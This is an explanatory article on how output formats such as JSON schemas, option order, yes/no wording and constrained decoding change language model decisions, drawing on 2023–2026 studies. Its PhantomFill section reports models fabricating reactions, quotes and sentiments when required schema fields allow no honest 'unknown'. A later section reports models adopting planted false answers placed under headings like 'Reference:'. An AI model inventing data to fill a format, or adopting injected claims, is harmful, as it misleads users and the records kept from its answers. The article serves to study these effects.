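# How output format changes language model decisions, and its use as a control lever

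## What an output format is and how it enters a decision

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train these models to answer questions, sort documents, grade other models' work and operate software. The *output format* is the form in which somebody requests or enforces the answer, as opposed to what the question asks. A model's *decision* is the option, verdict or action it commits to, whatever form expresses it. Changing the output format may change the same model's decision, which matters most where a program acts on the answer before any person reads it.

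Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on headphones bought forty days ago, saying the left side never worked. The shop accepts returns for thirty days. An employee can ask a model in four ways whether the shop should give the refund.

Without instructions about format, the model answers in *free text*, which is ordinary prose with no required structure. It may write that the policy rules out the refund, add that a fault present on delivery could change that, and suggest asking for a photo. A reader may or may not find a decision in that answer.

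If the employee adds "A. Approve. B. Deny. Reply with one letter", the question becomes a *forced choice*, a format that allows only the listed options. The photo is no longer a possible answer unless the employee lists it.

The employee can also ask for JSON, a notation that stores information in named slots inside braces. The reply might be `{"decision": "deny"}`, where `decision` is the *field name*. A *schema* specifies which fields the answer must contain and which values each may take. If the schema allows only "approve" and "deny" for `decision`, the field is an *enum*, meaning that it accepts only values from a fixed list.

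Finally, the shop's software can give the model a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. If the model writes `{"name": "issue_refund", "input": {"order": 1182, "amount": 59}}`, the software pays out 59 dollars. This is a *tool call*, a structured output that software carries out as an action. Writing the call both approves the refund and triggers the payment, and the model can deny the refund by not writing the call.

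Software needs structured answers. A program that pays refunds, for example, must find the verdict in an expected place, with an expected spelling. One missing brace can stop the program, and *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that the systems that receive the output cannot recover from a malformed reply.

### One token at a time

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the answer so far. Software then picks one token, either at random in proportion to those probabilities or by taking the most probable, and adds it to the answer. The model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token given the prompt, times that of the second given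 the prompt and the first, and so on to the end.

The model formats its answer as it writes it, not in a separate step afterwards. In the JSON version of the refund decision, the text before the verdict already ends with `{"decision": "`, and the brace, quotation marks and field name all affect what the model writes next. In the prose version, the verdict may follow three sentences about the policy and the fault.

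A field name is a label that lets a program find a value later. It is also text that comes before the value in the model's output, which is why Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, treats its wording as a kind of instruction. A shop could store the same verdict under `refund_approved` or `policy_exception` and convert either into the same database record, but the model would generate the verdict after different text in each case.

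The order of the fields matters for the same reason. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, states that fields will appear in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that required fields come first, followed by optional ones. If a developer using Anthropic's models lists an optional `reason` before a required `decision`, the model will output the decision before it has written any grounds for it, which can reduce accuracy on problems that take several steps.

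Tool calls work in the same way. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026) that a server merges the conversation, the standing instructions and the list of tools into one long prompt with special marker tokens. A model trained on many such texts will at some point write a sequence that the software treats as the start of a call. So whether the shop's model acts at all depends on how probable that opening sequence is compared with ordinary words. The model writes the order number and the amount later.

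### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A *format request* is an instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in JSON with the fields below". Like any other prompt text, it makes some continuations more likely, but the model may not follow it. *Constrained decoding* masks, or blocks, every token that would break the required format at each step of generation. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), prompting only shifts the probabilities of continuations, whereas masking removes some continuations entirely. Masking guarantees that the decoder can emit only allowed tokens, but not that the model assigns those tokens a high probability.

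OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company's software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After every token, it uses these rules to work out which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The permitted tokens change as the text grows. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start but not once the text reads `{"val`. This process doesn't check the content, and OpenAI warns that the values inside a valid object can still be wrong.

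Products differ in how strictly they enforce a format. OpenAI's older "JSON mode" ensures valid JSON but no particular schema, so a reply of `{"verdict": "hmm"}` would pass. Anthropic offers a strict setting for tool calls. Without it, a booking tool that needs the number 2 may receive the word "two", according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. Ronacher says that without constraints, the model is merely following a learned convention.

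Enforcing a format without also requesting it in the prompt can fail. OpenAI tells developers who use JSON mode to ask for JSON in the prompt too, because otherwise the model may generate whitespace until it reaches its length limit. This probably happens because JSON allows whitespace before the first brace, so the mask doesn't block it, and nothing in the prompt makes the brace likely.

Commercial products often combine a format request in the prompt with a constraint on the decoder. When a developer turns on Anthropic's structured outputs, the service automatically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) explaining the expected format. This changes both the prompt and the decoder, so the developer can't tell which change affected the answers by comparing them before and after. Keeping the prompt fixed and switching only the masking, as Lee and colleagues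 do, isolates the effect of the constraint.

The enforcement also has gaps. At both companies, a safety refusal overrides the schema, and a reply that hits the length limit may stop partway through an object. Anthropic's grammar does not apply to the model's thinking, the working text it can write before its visible reply.

### What masking does to the probabilities

Write p(v) for the probability that the model gives to token v at some step, and A for the set of permitted tokens. Constrained decoding replaces p with

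q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A. Dividing by Z makes the surviving probabilities add up to one again. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call Z the *feasible mass*.

Suppose that at the point of the verdict the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.20, "deny" 0.10, and all other continuations, such as "It depends" or "First ask for", a total of 0.70. If the format permits only the two verdicts, the mask discards the 0.70 and Z is 0.30. The probability of "approve" rises to 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 and that of "deny" to 0.33. When the software samples from these probabilities, the model approves two times in three, compared with one in five without the format. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model approves every time. The model itself has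 not changed, and "approve" is still twice as likely as "deny".

Reddy and colleagues measure the disturbance at one step as log(1/Z), which is zero if the model would have complied anyway and 1.20 in the refund example (with natural logarithms). Their analysis also covers steps at which the grammar permits only one token, such as the opening brace. A model that was about to write "The answer is" may have given the brace a probability near zero, and it must now continue from a beginning that it would hardly ever have produced. This can shift its probabilities for the verdict several tokens later.

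*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that when an answer takes more than one token, masking token by token does not generally reproduce how the model would divide its probability among the valid complete answers. In the refund example, suppose the model gives "approve" and "deny" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token of the value. After "deny" it always closes the quotation marks. After "approve" it closes them only one time in ten, and otherwise continues with "if the photo shows damage". A bare approval therefore has a probability of 0.05 and a bare denial 0.50, so among valid complete answers denial has about 91 percent of the probability and approval about 9. Because the mask does not account for the probability of later tokens, it leaves both first tokens at 0.5, then forces the closing quotation mark if "approve" is chosen. Half of the replies are now unconditional approvals,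 and in most of those the model would have added a condition without the mask.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) separate constraints on form, such as braces and commas, from validity constraints, which rule out some of the possible answers. An enum is a validity constraint. They also prove that masking cannot make the right answer less probable if that answer is in the permitted set and the prompt, expected format and any reasoning text stay the same. This is because masking divides the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. If denial is right in the first refund example, masking raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.33.

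The proof is only about how often the answer is right, but a shop also cares which wrong answers it gets. In the same example, mistaken approvals rise from 0.20 to 0.67, because replies that would not have led to a payment become approvals. If the right answer was to ask for a photo, the proof's condition does not hold, and the probability of that answer drops to zero.

### Four things that look alike in a table of results

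Suppose an experimenter gives a model the same hundred refund cases twice, asking for its decisions once in prose and once in JSON. The results may differ because the model chose differently, because it was right more or less often, because the scoring software could not read some of the replies, or because the model's answers vary from run to run anyway. Published results do not always separate these explanations.

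A change of format can easily change a model's choices without changing its accuracy. If five correct denials become wrong approvals and five wrong approvals become correct denials, accuracy stays the same, but ten customers get a different decision. Only a case-by-case comparison will show this. When the options are labeled with letters, the comparison has to track the option each letter stands for, so that a move from A to B does not count as a change when the experimenter has only swapped the labels. Some questions have no right answer, so accuracy cannot be measured for them, but the choice can still change.

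Answers that the scoring program fails to read are harder to notice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer written as 18, $18, 18.0 or a sentence ending in 18. A strict reading rule misses some of these, and a loose one may pick up a number from the middle of the working. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), all 800 replies were correct, but the scoring program marked only 154 of 400 correct when the prompt contained no hint and none of 400 when it contained a misleading one, which looked like a powerful effect of the hint. Many replies ended with a source marker, which the prompt had asked for, and the program read the marker as part of the answer.

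Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, offer some bookkeeping for this. They devised it for models that revise their own answers, but the arithmetic works equally well for two formats. Suppose prose scores 70 out of 100 and JSON 78, with unreadable replies counting as wrong:

| What happened between prose and JSON | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Both replies readable, wrong answer became right | +3 |
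| Both replies readable, right answer became wrong | −2 |
| Prose reply unreadable, JSON reply right | +9 |
| Prose reply right, JSON reply unreadable | −2 |
| Total | +8 |

Only one of the eight points comes from cases in which the software could read both answers; the other seven reflect whether it could read the answers at all. Chen and colleagues caution that even the one point is not a clean measure of better judgement, since the cases with two readable answers are a selected group. This problem especially affects comparisons between free text and constrained decoding, because the constraint prevents most unreadable answers in only one of the two conditions.

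Careful reading does not remove run-to-run variation. Software that samples tokens at random can return different verdicts to the same prompt, and hosted models sometimes do so even when the experimenter requests the least random setting. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) therefore send exactly the same prompt twice and use the changes between the two runs as the baseline. If ten verdicts in a hundred differ between prose and JSON, and six differ between two identical runs in prose, the excess of four might be due to the format, though a single repeat cannot show which four.

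## Option order, labels and the words yes and no

The smallest format changes leave the question and the available answers the same. An experimenter can reorder the options, swap their letters, or replace "Do you approve the refund?" with "Do you oppose the refund?", which swaps the meanings of yes and no. These changes give the model no new reason to decide differently, whereas adding or removing an option changes what it can answer. *Position bias* is a tendency to favor an option because of its place in the list. A model's *stance* is the preference that remains once the effects of order, label and wording cancel out.

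### Early experiments on order and labels

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) measured how much reordering the options in five multiple-choice tests could raise or lower the scores of GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. On a logical deduction test, GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent with the original order, 97.3 percent with the most helpful orders and 84.2 percent with the most harmful. InstructGPT's best and worst scores on the same test were 74 points apart. These gaps are extreme cases, because finding such orders requires knowing the right answers. An ordinary shuffle helps on some questions and hurts on others, so it changes the total score much less.

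Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and its choice then depends on their position. Because they could not read the models' probabilities directly, they took the questions on which the answer had changed and asked the models whether more than one option was highly probable. The models answered yes in over 94 percent of cases.

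Moving an option in a lettered list usually changes both its position and its letter. Two groups tried to separate these effects in 2024. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), the first group, Zheng and colleagues, traced much of the bias to the letters themselves. A model may give the token "A" more probability than "C" regardless of what the options contain.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested the effects of letters and order separately. To test the letters, they left the options in place and reversed the labels to run D, C, B, A. To test order, they moved each option together with its letter. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemini Pro changed 19 percent of its answers when only the letters changed and 32 percent when only the order changed. Order had the larger effect in 17 of 18 combinations of test and model for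 PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. The smallest answered A to 57 percent of the questions in one science test and never answered D, although D was right about a quarter of the time.

### Option order in 2026

Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so each option appeared once in each position. Across the rotations, a model that follows the content picks the same option every time and so uses each letter once, while a model that always answers A picks a different option each time.

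The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the option letters. A common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, is exactly the product of the two. Suppose one model flips on 40 percent of questions with a skew of 0.05, and another flips on 10 percent with a skew of 0.20. Both score 0.02, although the first changes its decision four times as often.

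One remedy divides each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter. This evens out how often the model picks each letter, but hardly reduces the number of questions whose answer changes when the options are reordered. Another remedy asks the question in two opposite orders and multiplies the probabilities each option receives. Ok and colleagues found that this removes about a third of those changes. Part of the reduction comes from questions where the model picks the same wrong option in every order.

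More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that changes its answer when the options are reordered must be wrong in at least one order. With K options and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A). At 98.8 percent accuracy on five-option questions, the limit is 6 percent. Within each test, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had conjectured.

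This ceiling helps in interpreting the clearest null result on recent reasoning models, which write working text before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test for eight such models. No model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent with the original order and 98.7 with the shuffled one, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9 and 98.0. For the six larger models, between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 25 to 30 percent for the two small models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

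Ku infers from the balance of gains and losses that the small models' changes were random. But gains and losses would also balance for a model with a strong position bias, since a random shuffle moves right answers into the favored position about as often as out of it. Two of Ku's other results are better evidence against position bias. The models' answers were spread about evenly over the letters, and when Ku asked each question five times unchanged, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35 and 45 percent of questions. That much variation could explain the changes without any effect of order.

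*Maya a1* (2026) reports a test of gemma4-31b, an open-weight model, on simple classification tasks that left more room for flips. Across every rotation of the options, the model's choice changed on none of 58 support tickets, 0.9 percent of 106 sentiment items and 2.4 percent of 82 hardware items. The hardware items had five options, and the model's accuracy on them would have allowed a flip rate of up to 17 percent, so high accuracy alone does not explain the low rate.

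Position also had little effect in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests whether models can answer legal questions from the options alone. The experimenters put the right option in each of the four positions in turn for 400 items and three models. Average accuracy stayed within 0.022 of its value in the original order. The models' successes therefore came from something in the wording of the right option, which shuffling does not change.

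Option order can change individual decisions even when it barely changes the overall rate. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one of three options is "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6 percent of the time when it came first and about 95.3 percent of the time in the other two positions. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8 percent of items, the model switched between answering and choosing "unknown" when only the order of the options changed.

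The accuracy ceiling does not apply to questions without a right answer, and order can matter much more there. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about somebody violating a moral principle such as loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The models could not reason first, and the experimenters read their choices from the probabilities of the first token. They used six sets of stories that differed in severity and tried to derive a ranking of seven principles from each set.

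Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking in 26 of 30 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with three of its six sets unaffected. This is a strict measure, because a ranking of seven principles depends on 21 comparisons and changes if even one crosses 50 percent. But some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, the principle whose violation had ranked as the worst dropped to second from last.

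When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking differed from all twelve rankings that went into it. Averaging over formats yields a number whether or not the model has a stable preference, so a consistent averaged ranking is weak evidence of one.

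### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

The answer to a yes-or-no question can reflect more than the model's verdict. Suppose the shop asks a model "Do you approve the refund? Answer yes or no", and the model replies "no". It may have done so because it opposes the refund, because it favors the word "no", or because it favors the option listed last. The usual check is to ask "Do you oppose the refund?" as well, to which a consistent model should say "yes". If it says "no" again, something other than its view of the refund has affected at least one answer, but the check does not show what.

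*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the possible causes by *crossing* them, or varying each independently of the others. The experiment uses twenty established moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save several. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. The experiment tests ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model may reason before answering. The models answered 1.35 million separate requests, mostly in July and August 2026. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two, which are about a vet.

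The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one respect. Let p+ be the probability that the model favors a given course when doing so requires the answer "yes", and p− the probability that it favors the same course when doing so requires "no". Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

Here z estimates the model's stance and b measures the format's effect. Both range from −1 to 1. z is positive if the model favors the course on average, and b is zero if the model favors it equally often in both versions.

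Suppose the model says "yes" to "Do you approve the refund?" 80 percent of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose the refund?" 40 percent of the time. Both answers favor the refund, so p+ is 0.8 and p− is 0.4, which gives a z of 0.2 and a b of 0.4. The model leans slightly toward approving the refund and more strongly toward saying "yes". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model clearly supports the refund, and someone who asked only the second would conclude that it leans against it.

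A stance of zero is ambiguous. A model that answers at random has p+ and p− of 0.5, so z and b are both zero. A model that says "yes" to everything has p+ of 1 and p− of 0, so z is also zero, but b is 1. The formula for z removes the format's effect from the estimate, but it cannot recover a preference that doesn't show in the answers.

To separate word from position, Huang asked both questions with the instruction "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". Call the two resulting values of b b₁ and b₂. Then

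word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

When the order changes, the position effect reverses and the word effect stays the same. Their sum is b₁, the apparent bias an evaluator would find by asking the two opposite questions with "yes" listed first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91, meaning it answered "no" about 95 percent of the time, averaged over questions about approving and opposing. Its tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70, and its tendency to choose the last option accounted for −0.21. When the prompt listed "no" first, these tendencies opposed each other and the bias shrank to roughly −0.5. The direction is clear, but the exact sizes are uncertain because only 43 percent of this model's planned groups of four matching questions had readable answers to all four.

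### The pull toward an affirmative verdict

Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" in a prompt can isolate the effect of option order. It cannot separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of the affirmative verdict, because "yes" expresses that verdict in either order. If a model were biased toward affirming but against the word "yes", the two biases could cancel out and the model would appear unbiased.

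Huang broke this link by changing what the letters mean between prompts. One prompt asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another reverses them. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer the question about the refund.

| Question and key | Always favors the refund | Always picks A | Always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Approve? A = no, B = yes | B | A | B |
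| Oppose? A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Oppose? A = no, B = yes | A | A | B |

Each respondent gives a different pattern of answers. Listing the two letters in both orders doubles the four prompts to eight and also separates the effect of position. A consistent respondent gives the affirmative verdict half the time, whatever its view, because half the questions are about approving and half are about opposing.

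GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions. When it answered with letters, its bias toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42, so it affirmed about 71 percent of the time. An evaluator who used only the yes-or-no check would have ranked Luna among the least biased models and Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased.

| Model and setting | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict (A/B labels) |
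|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

*Positive values mean a pull toward "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.*

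Luna's pull also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. It was between +0.16 and +0.42 at every level of reasoning with each of five label pairs, so the letters A and B are unlikely to be the cause.

It is less clear why the pull toward affirming was absent from the yes-or-no questions. An aversion to the word "yes" may have cancelled it out in English, but another of Huang's results does not fit that explanation well. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, with their meanings swapped in half the prompts, Luna's pull toward affirming was +0.36 and its pull toward the word for yes was only +0.02. A similar aversion might have shown up here too. Perhaps the extra step of translating a verdict into a label contributes to the pull toward affirming.

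The verdict pull also depends on how the question is worded. In another experiment, Huang replaced the approve-or-oppose pairs with pairs about opposite actions, along the lines of "Should the shop pay?" and "Should the shop keep the money?" Luna's verdict pull with A and B shrank from +0.42 to +0.13, and with two other label pairs it shrank to +0.13 and +0.07. None of the three was clearly different from zero. A pull toward the word "no" appeared, at −0.29. The +0.42 is therefore a result for Luna with one way of asking, and it doesn't show that the model has a general tendency to agree.

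Of the 23 configurations, 20 still showed at least one effect after a correction for testing many effects at once. The exceptions were GPT-5.5 at high effort and both Gemini models, in which no effect reached 0.06. The uncertainty is considerable despite the million requests, because they repeated only 18 dilemmas.

More reasoning usually reduced the effects, though unevenly. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Its apparent bias stayed at about −0.08, so an evaluator using only the yes-or-no check would have missed the improvement.

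In Claude Sonnet 4.6, a measure of the effect of option order roughly halved between June and August 2026, although the model's identifier stayed the same. The difference between the approve and oppose questions did not change.

### Why close decisions are the most sensitive

A model can look unbiased because the questions were easy for it. Huang describes the relationship with a logistic curve:

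p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here θ is the model's stance measured by a separate set of ratings, m is how far the format shifts it, and s is how gradually the answer changes from no to yes as the stance rises. When s is small, even a slight preference produces nearly the same answer every time.

If m and s are both 0.3, an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) gives p+ = 0.73 and p− = 0.27, so the pull b is 0.46. With the same format shift, a dilemma where θ = 0.9 gives p+ = 0.98 and p− = 0.88, so b is only 0.10. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but in the second its preference is too strong for the format to change many answers.

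This helps distinguish models with similarly small biases. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word or position effect, which is fairly good evidence that neither affects its choices much. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. According to the fitted curve, its small apparent bias comes from two larger biases in opposite directions, which its firm preferences on the other dilemmas mostly hide.

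Huang tested the curve by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior on ten new dilemmas. The average word effect was predicted to be −0.44 and was observed to be −0.49. The average position effect was predicted to be −0.37 and was observed to be −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have worked better for position. The curve is useful for understanding averages, but developers cannot yet use it to predict which decisions a change of format will alter.

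### Ratings and free text as independent measures

If every answer depended on the format, the models would have no stance. Huang therefore measured their views in two other ways that don't use yes, no or lettered options.

The first method is to ask the model to rate how acceptable each course of action is on a numerical scale. The stance θ is the average rating of one course minus that of the other, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model rates paying the refund at 7 out of 10 and keeping the money at 4, θ is 0.3. Huang tested 24 versions of the question, varying the length of the scale, which end meant "acceptable", the wording and which course the model rated. The typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, which is not negligible but is small compared with the apparent bias of −0.91 in the yes-or-no answers.

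Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question, but its numerical ratings ranged from −0.95 in one dilemma to +0.67 in another. The yes-or-no format hid differences that appeared consistently in the ratings.

The second method asks the model to state in its own words what it would do. A separate model then reads the reply and records which course the first model chose, or that it made no clear choice. Huang had models from two families read 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. Both found a clear choice in 97.5 percent of the replies. They classified 99.3 percent the same way, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply contained a clear choice.

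Agreement between the readers shows only that the replies were easy to classify. The evidence that the replies reflect a stable stance comes from comparing the methods. In the typical configuration, the free-text choices correlated with the ratings at 0.87 across dilemmas, and equally strongly with z from the yes-or-no questions. Three quite different formats put the dilemmas in much the same order, which would be hard to explain if the models had no stable preferences about them.

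The methods can give correlated results and still differ on where approval begins. If free text made a model somewhat more willing to break rules in every dilemma, the order of the dilemmas and the correlation would stay the same, but the model's verdict would change in some close cases. Huang's results support a stable ordering, with firm answers at the extremes. They are weaker evidence of a stable stance in close cases, where the format has the most influence.

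The unstable moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues found are compatible with this. They asked models to choose between two violations without reasoning, and many of the choices were close to even. When choices are that close, the order of the options can determine the ranking. Huang's method improves on averaging alone by comparing the average with ratings and free text that were not used to calculate it.

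Free text is also a format with its own effects. Huang's prompts included the instruction "You must decide", which encourages commitment, so the 97.5 percent may not carry over to ordinary conversation. The second model also sometimes has to judge how definite a reply is. In a set of difficult cases that Huang also read, his judgement of whether the reply committed to a course matched one reader's 88 percent of the time and the other's 78 percent. A system that acts on such transcriptions needs a procedure for replies without a clear choice.

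### Removing the option letters

Removing the letters can also change how readily a model accepts false information. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Without any hint, it answered 85.4 percent correctly. When they put a false statement before each question, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that wrong option, GPT-5.5 gave that wrong answer 72.4 percent of the time.

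Another version listed the options without letters and asked for a short phrase. The model adopted the wrong answer in only 15.2 percent of cases. Checking 200 replies by hand changed none of the adoption rates by more than 0.6 points, so errors in reading the phrases cannot explain the drop.

The size of the drop depended on the heading in front of the false statement:

| Heading | Wrong answers adopted, with letters | Wrong answers adopted, short phrase without letters |
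|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 15.2% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% | 52.6% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% | 5.2% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the heading and the answer format affect adoption separately, but the table shows that they also interact. Removing the letters nearly eliminated the influence of an unmarked false statement but barely reduced the influence of one marked as a reference. This may be because a bare "The answer is (B)" mainly gives the model a letter to copy, while "Reference:" presents the claim as information to use. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the short-phrase version changed both the list of options and the form of the reply.

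The second row matters most to developers, because software that supplies a model with retrieved documents often puts a heading such as "Reference:" above them. With such a heading, dropping the letters reduced the adoption of false answers by only four points.

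## Which answers the format allows

Unlike reordering or relabeling the options, leaving one out prevents the model from choosing it. If the shop's list lacks "ask for a photo", averaging the model's choices over different orders and labels can't recover that answer.

The answer a format leaves out is often "I don't know". A model can always say in prose that it lacks the information, but in JSON it can do so only if a field allows that answer. An *escape value* is a permitted value, such as "insufficient evidence", that lets the model decline to answer.

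### PhantomFill: questions without an answer

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models questions that their inputs could not answer and varied only the output format. The main set has forty social media posts, each with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people reacted. Any specific claim about the reaction was therefore invented, so a short program could score the JSON outputs. A language model scored the prose outputs.

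There were three formats:

- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with escape values:** enum fields accept "insufficient_evidence", and the other fields accept null, which marks an empty value in JSON.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote. No field has an escape value.

The table gives the percentage of replies that contained invented content. Most cells represent forty replies.

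| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (broke the schema in 39 of 53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (broke the schema in 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
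| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of forty prose replies and in all forty replies with required fields. It invented none when the JSON fields had escape values, so the difference came from whether the format allowed the honest answer, not from JSON itself.

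Ten of the thirteen models invented reactions in 100 percent of their replies with required fields, but this number overstates the effect of the format. Nine of the ten, all open-weight models with at most 26 billion parameters, already invented reactions in 65 to 100 percent of their prose replies. Qwen3.5 2B did so in all of them, so the format could not raise its rate. The evidence that the format turns honest answers into invented ones therefore comes from GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 showed the same reversal on a second set of inputs, twenty support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented content in none of its replies in prose or with escape values, and in all of its replies with required fields.

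Two Claude models mostly broke the schema instead of inventing data. Haiku 4.5 always replied in prose, explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly, and Opus 4.8 did so in about three quarters of trials. On the support tickets, no Claude model invented anything in any format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, while Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the missing evidence caused the refusals, not the schema.

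A program built to parse the schema can't read these refusals. The models could refuse this way only because Usman requested the format without enforcing it. Constrained decoding would have blocked the prose replies, and Usman did not test the Claude models under it, so Haiku's rate of zero may not hold in a service that enforces its schemas. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented data and broken schemas entirely.

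### Fixed lists and text fields

In the support tickets, the problem depended on the field. With required fields, GPT-5.5 chose a definite customer sentiment in all 20 replies and invented complaints in three. It never invented a customer quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the quote field.

The quote field accepts any text, including a disclaimer, but the sentiment field is an enum whose every value is a claim about the customer. A developer can fix this by adding a value that makes no claim, such as "unknown", and Usman suggests automatically checking for required enums that lack one.

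The sentiment errors on the tickets are milder than the word "fabrication" suggests. For example, GPT-5.5 might report that a customer was "frustrated" because the ticket recorded a high priority and three earlier contacts. A support worker might guess the same, but the database stores the guess in the same form as a fact, so later readers can't tell them apart. On the social media posts, GPT-5.5 went further and listed themes from replies it had never seen.

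### An instruction not to guess

Developers often try to prevent invented answers by forbidding them in the prompt. Usman instructed the model not to infer sentiment and to say so when it had no data on reactions. When the model answered in prose, this cut the rate of invented reactions from 39 to 4 percent, although these figures come from an earlier version of the task.

With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested: GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma models. Phi-4 went from inventing every answer to filling every field with null. Opus rarely invented anything with or without the instruction.

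Each model had only ten trials, so a model that invented an answer in all ten could still do so as little as about 72 percent of the time, based on a 95 percent confidence interval. The instruction may therefore have helped the four models a little, but it's unlikely to have worked nearly as well as it did in prose.

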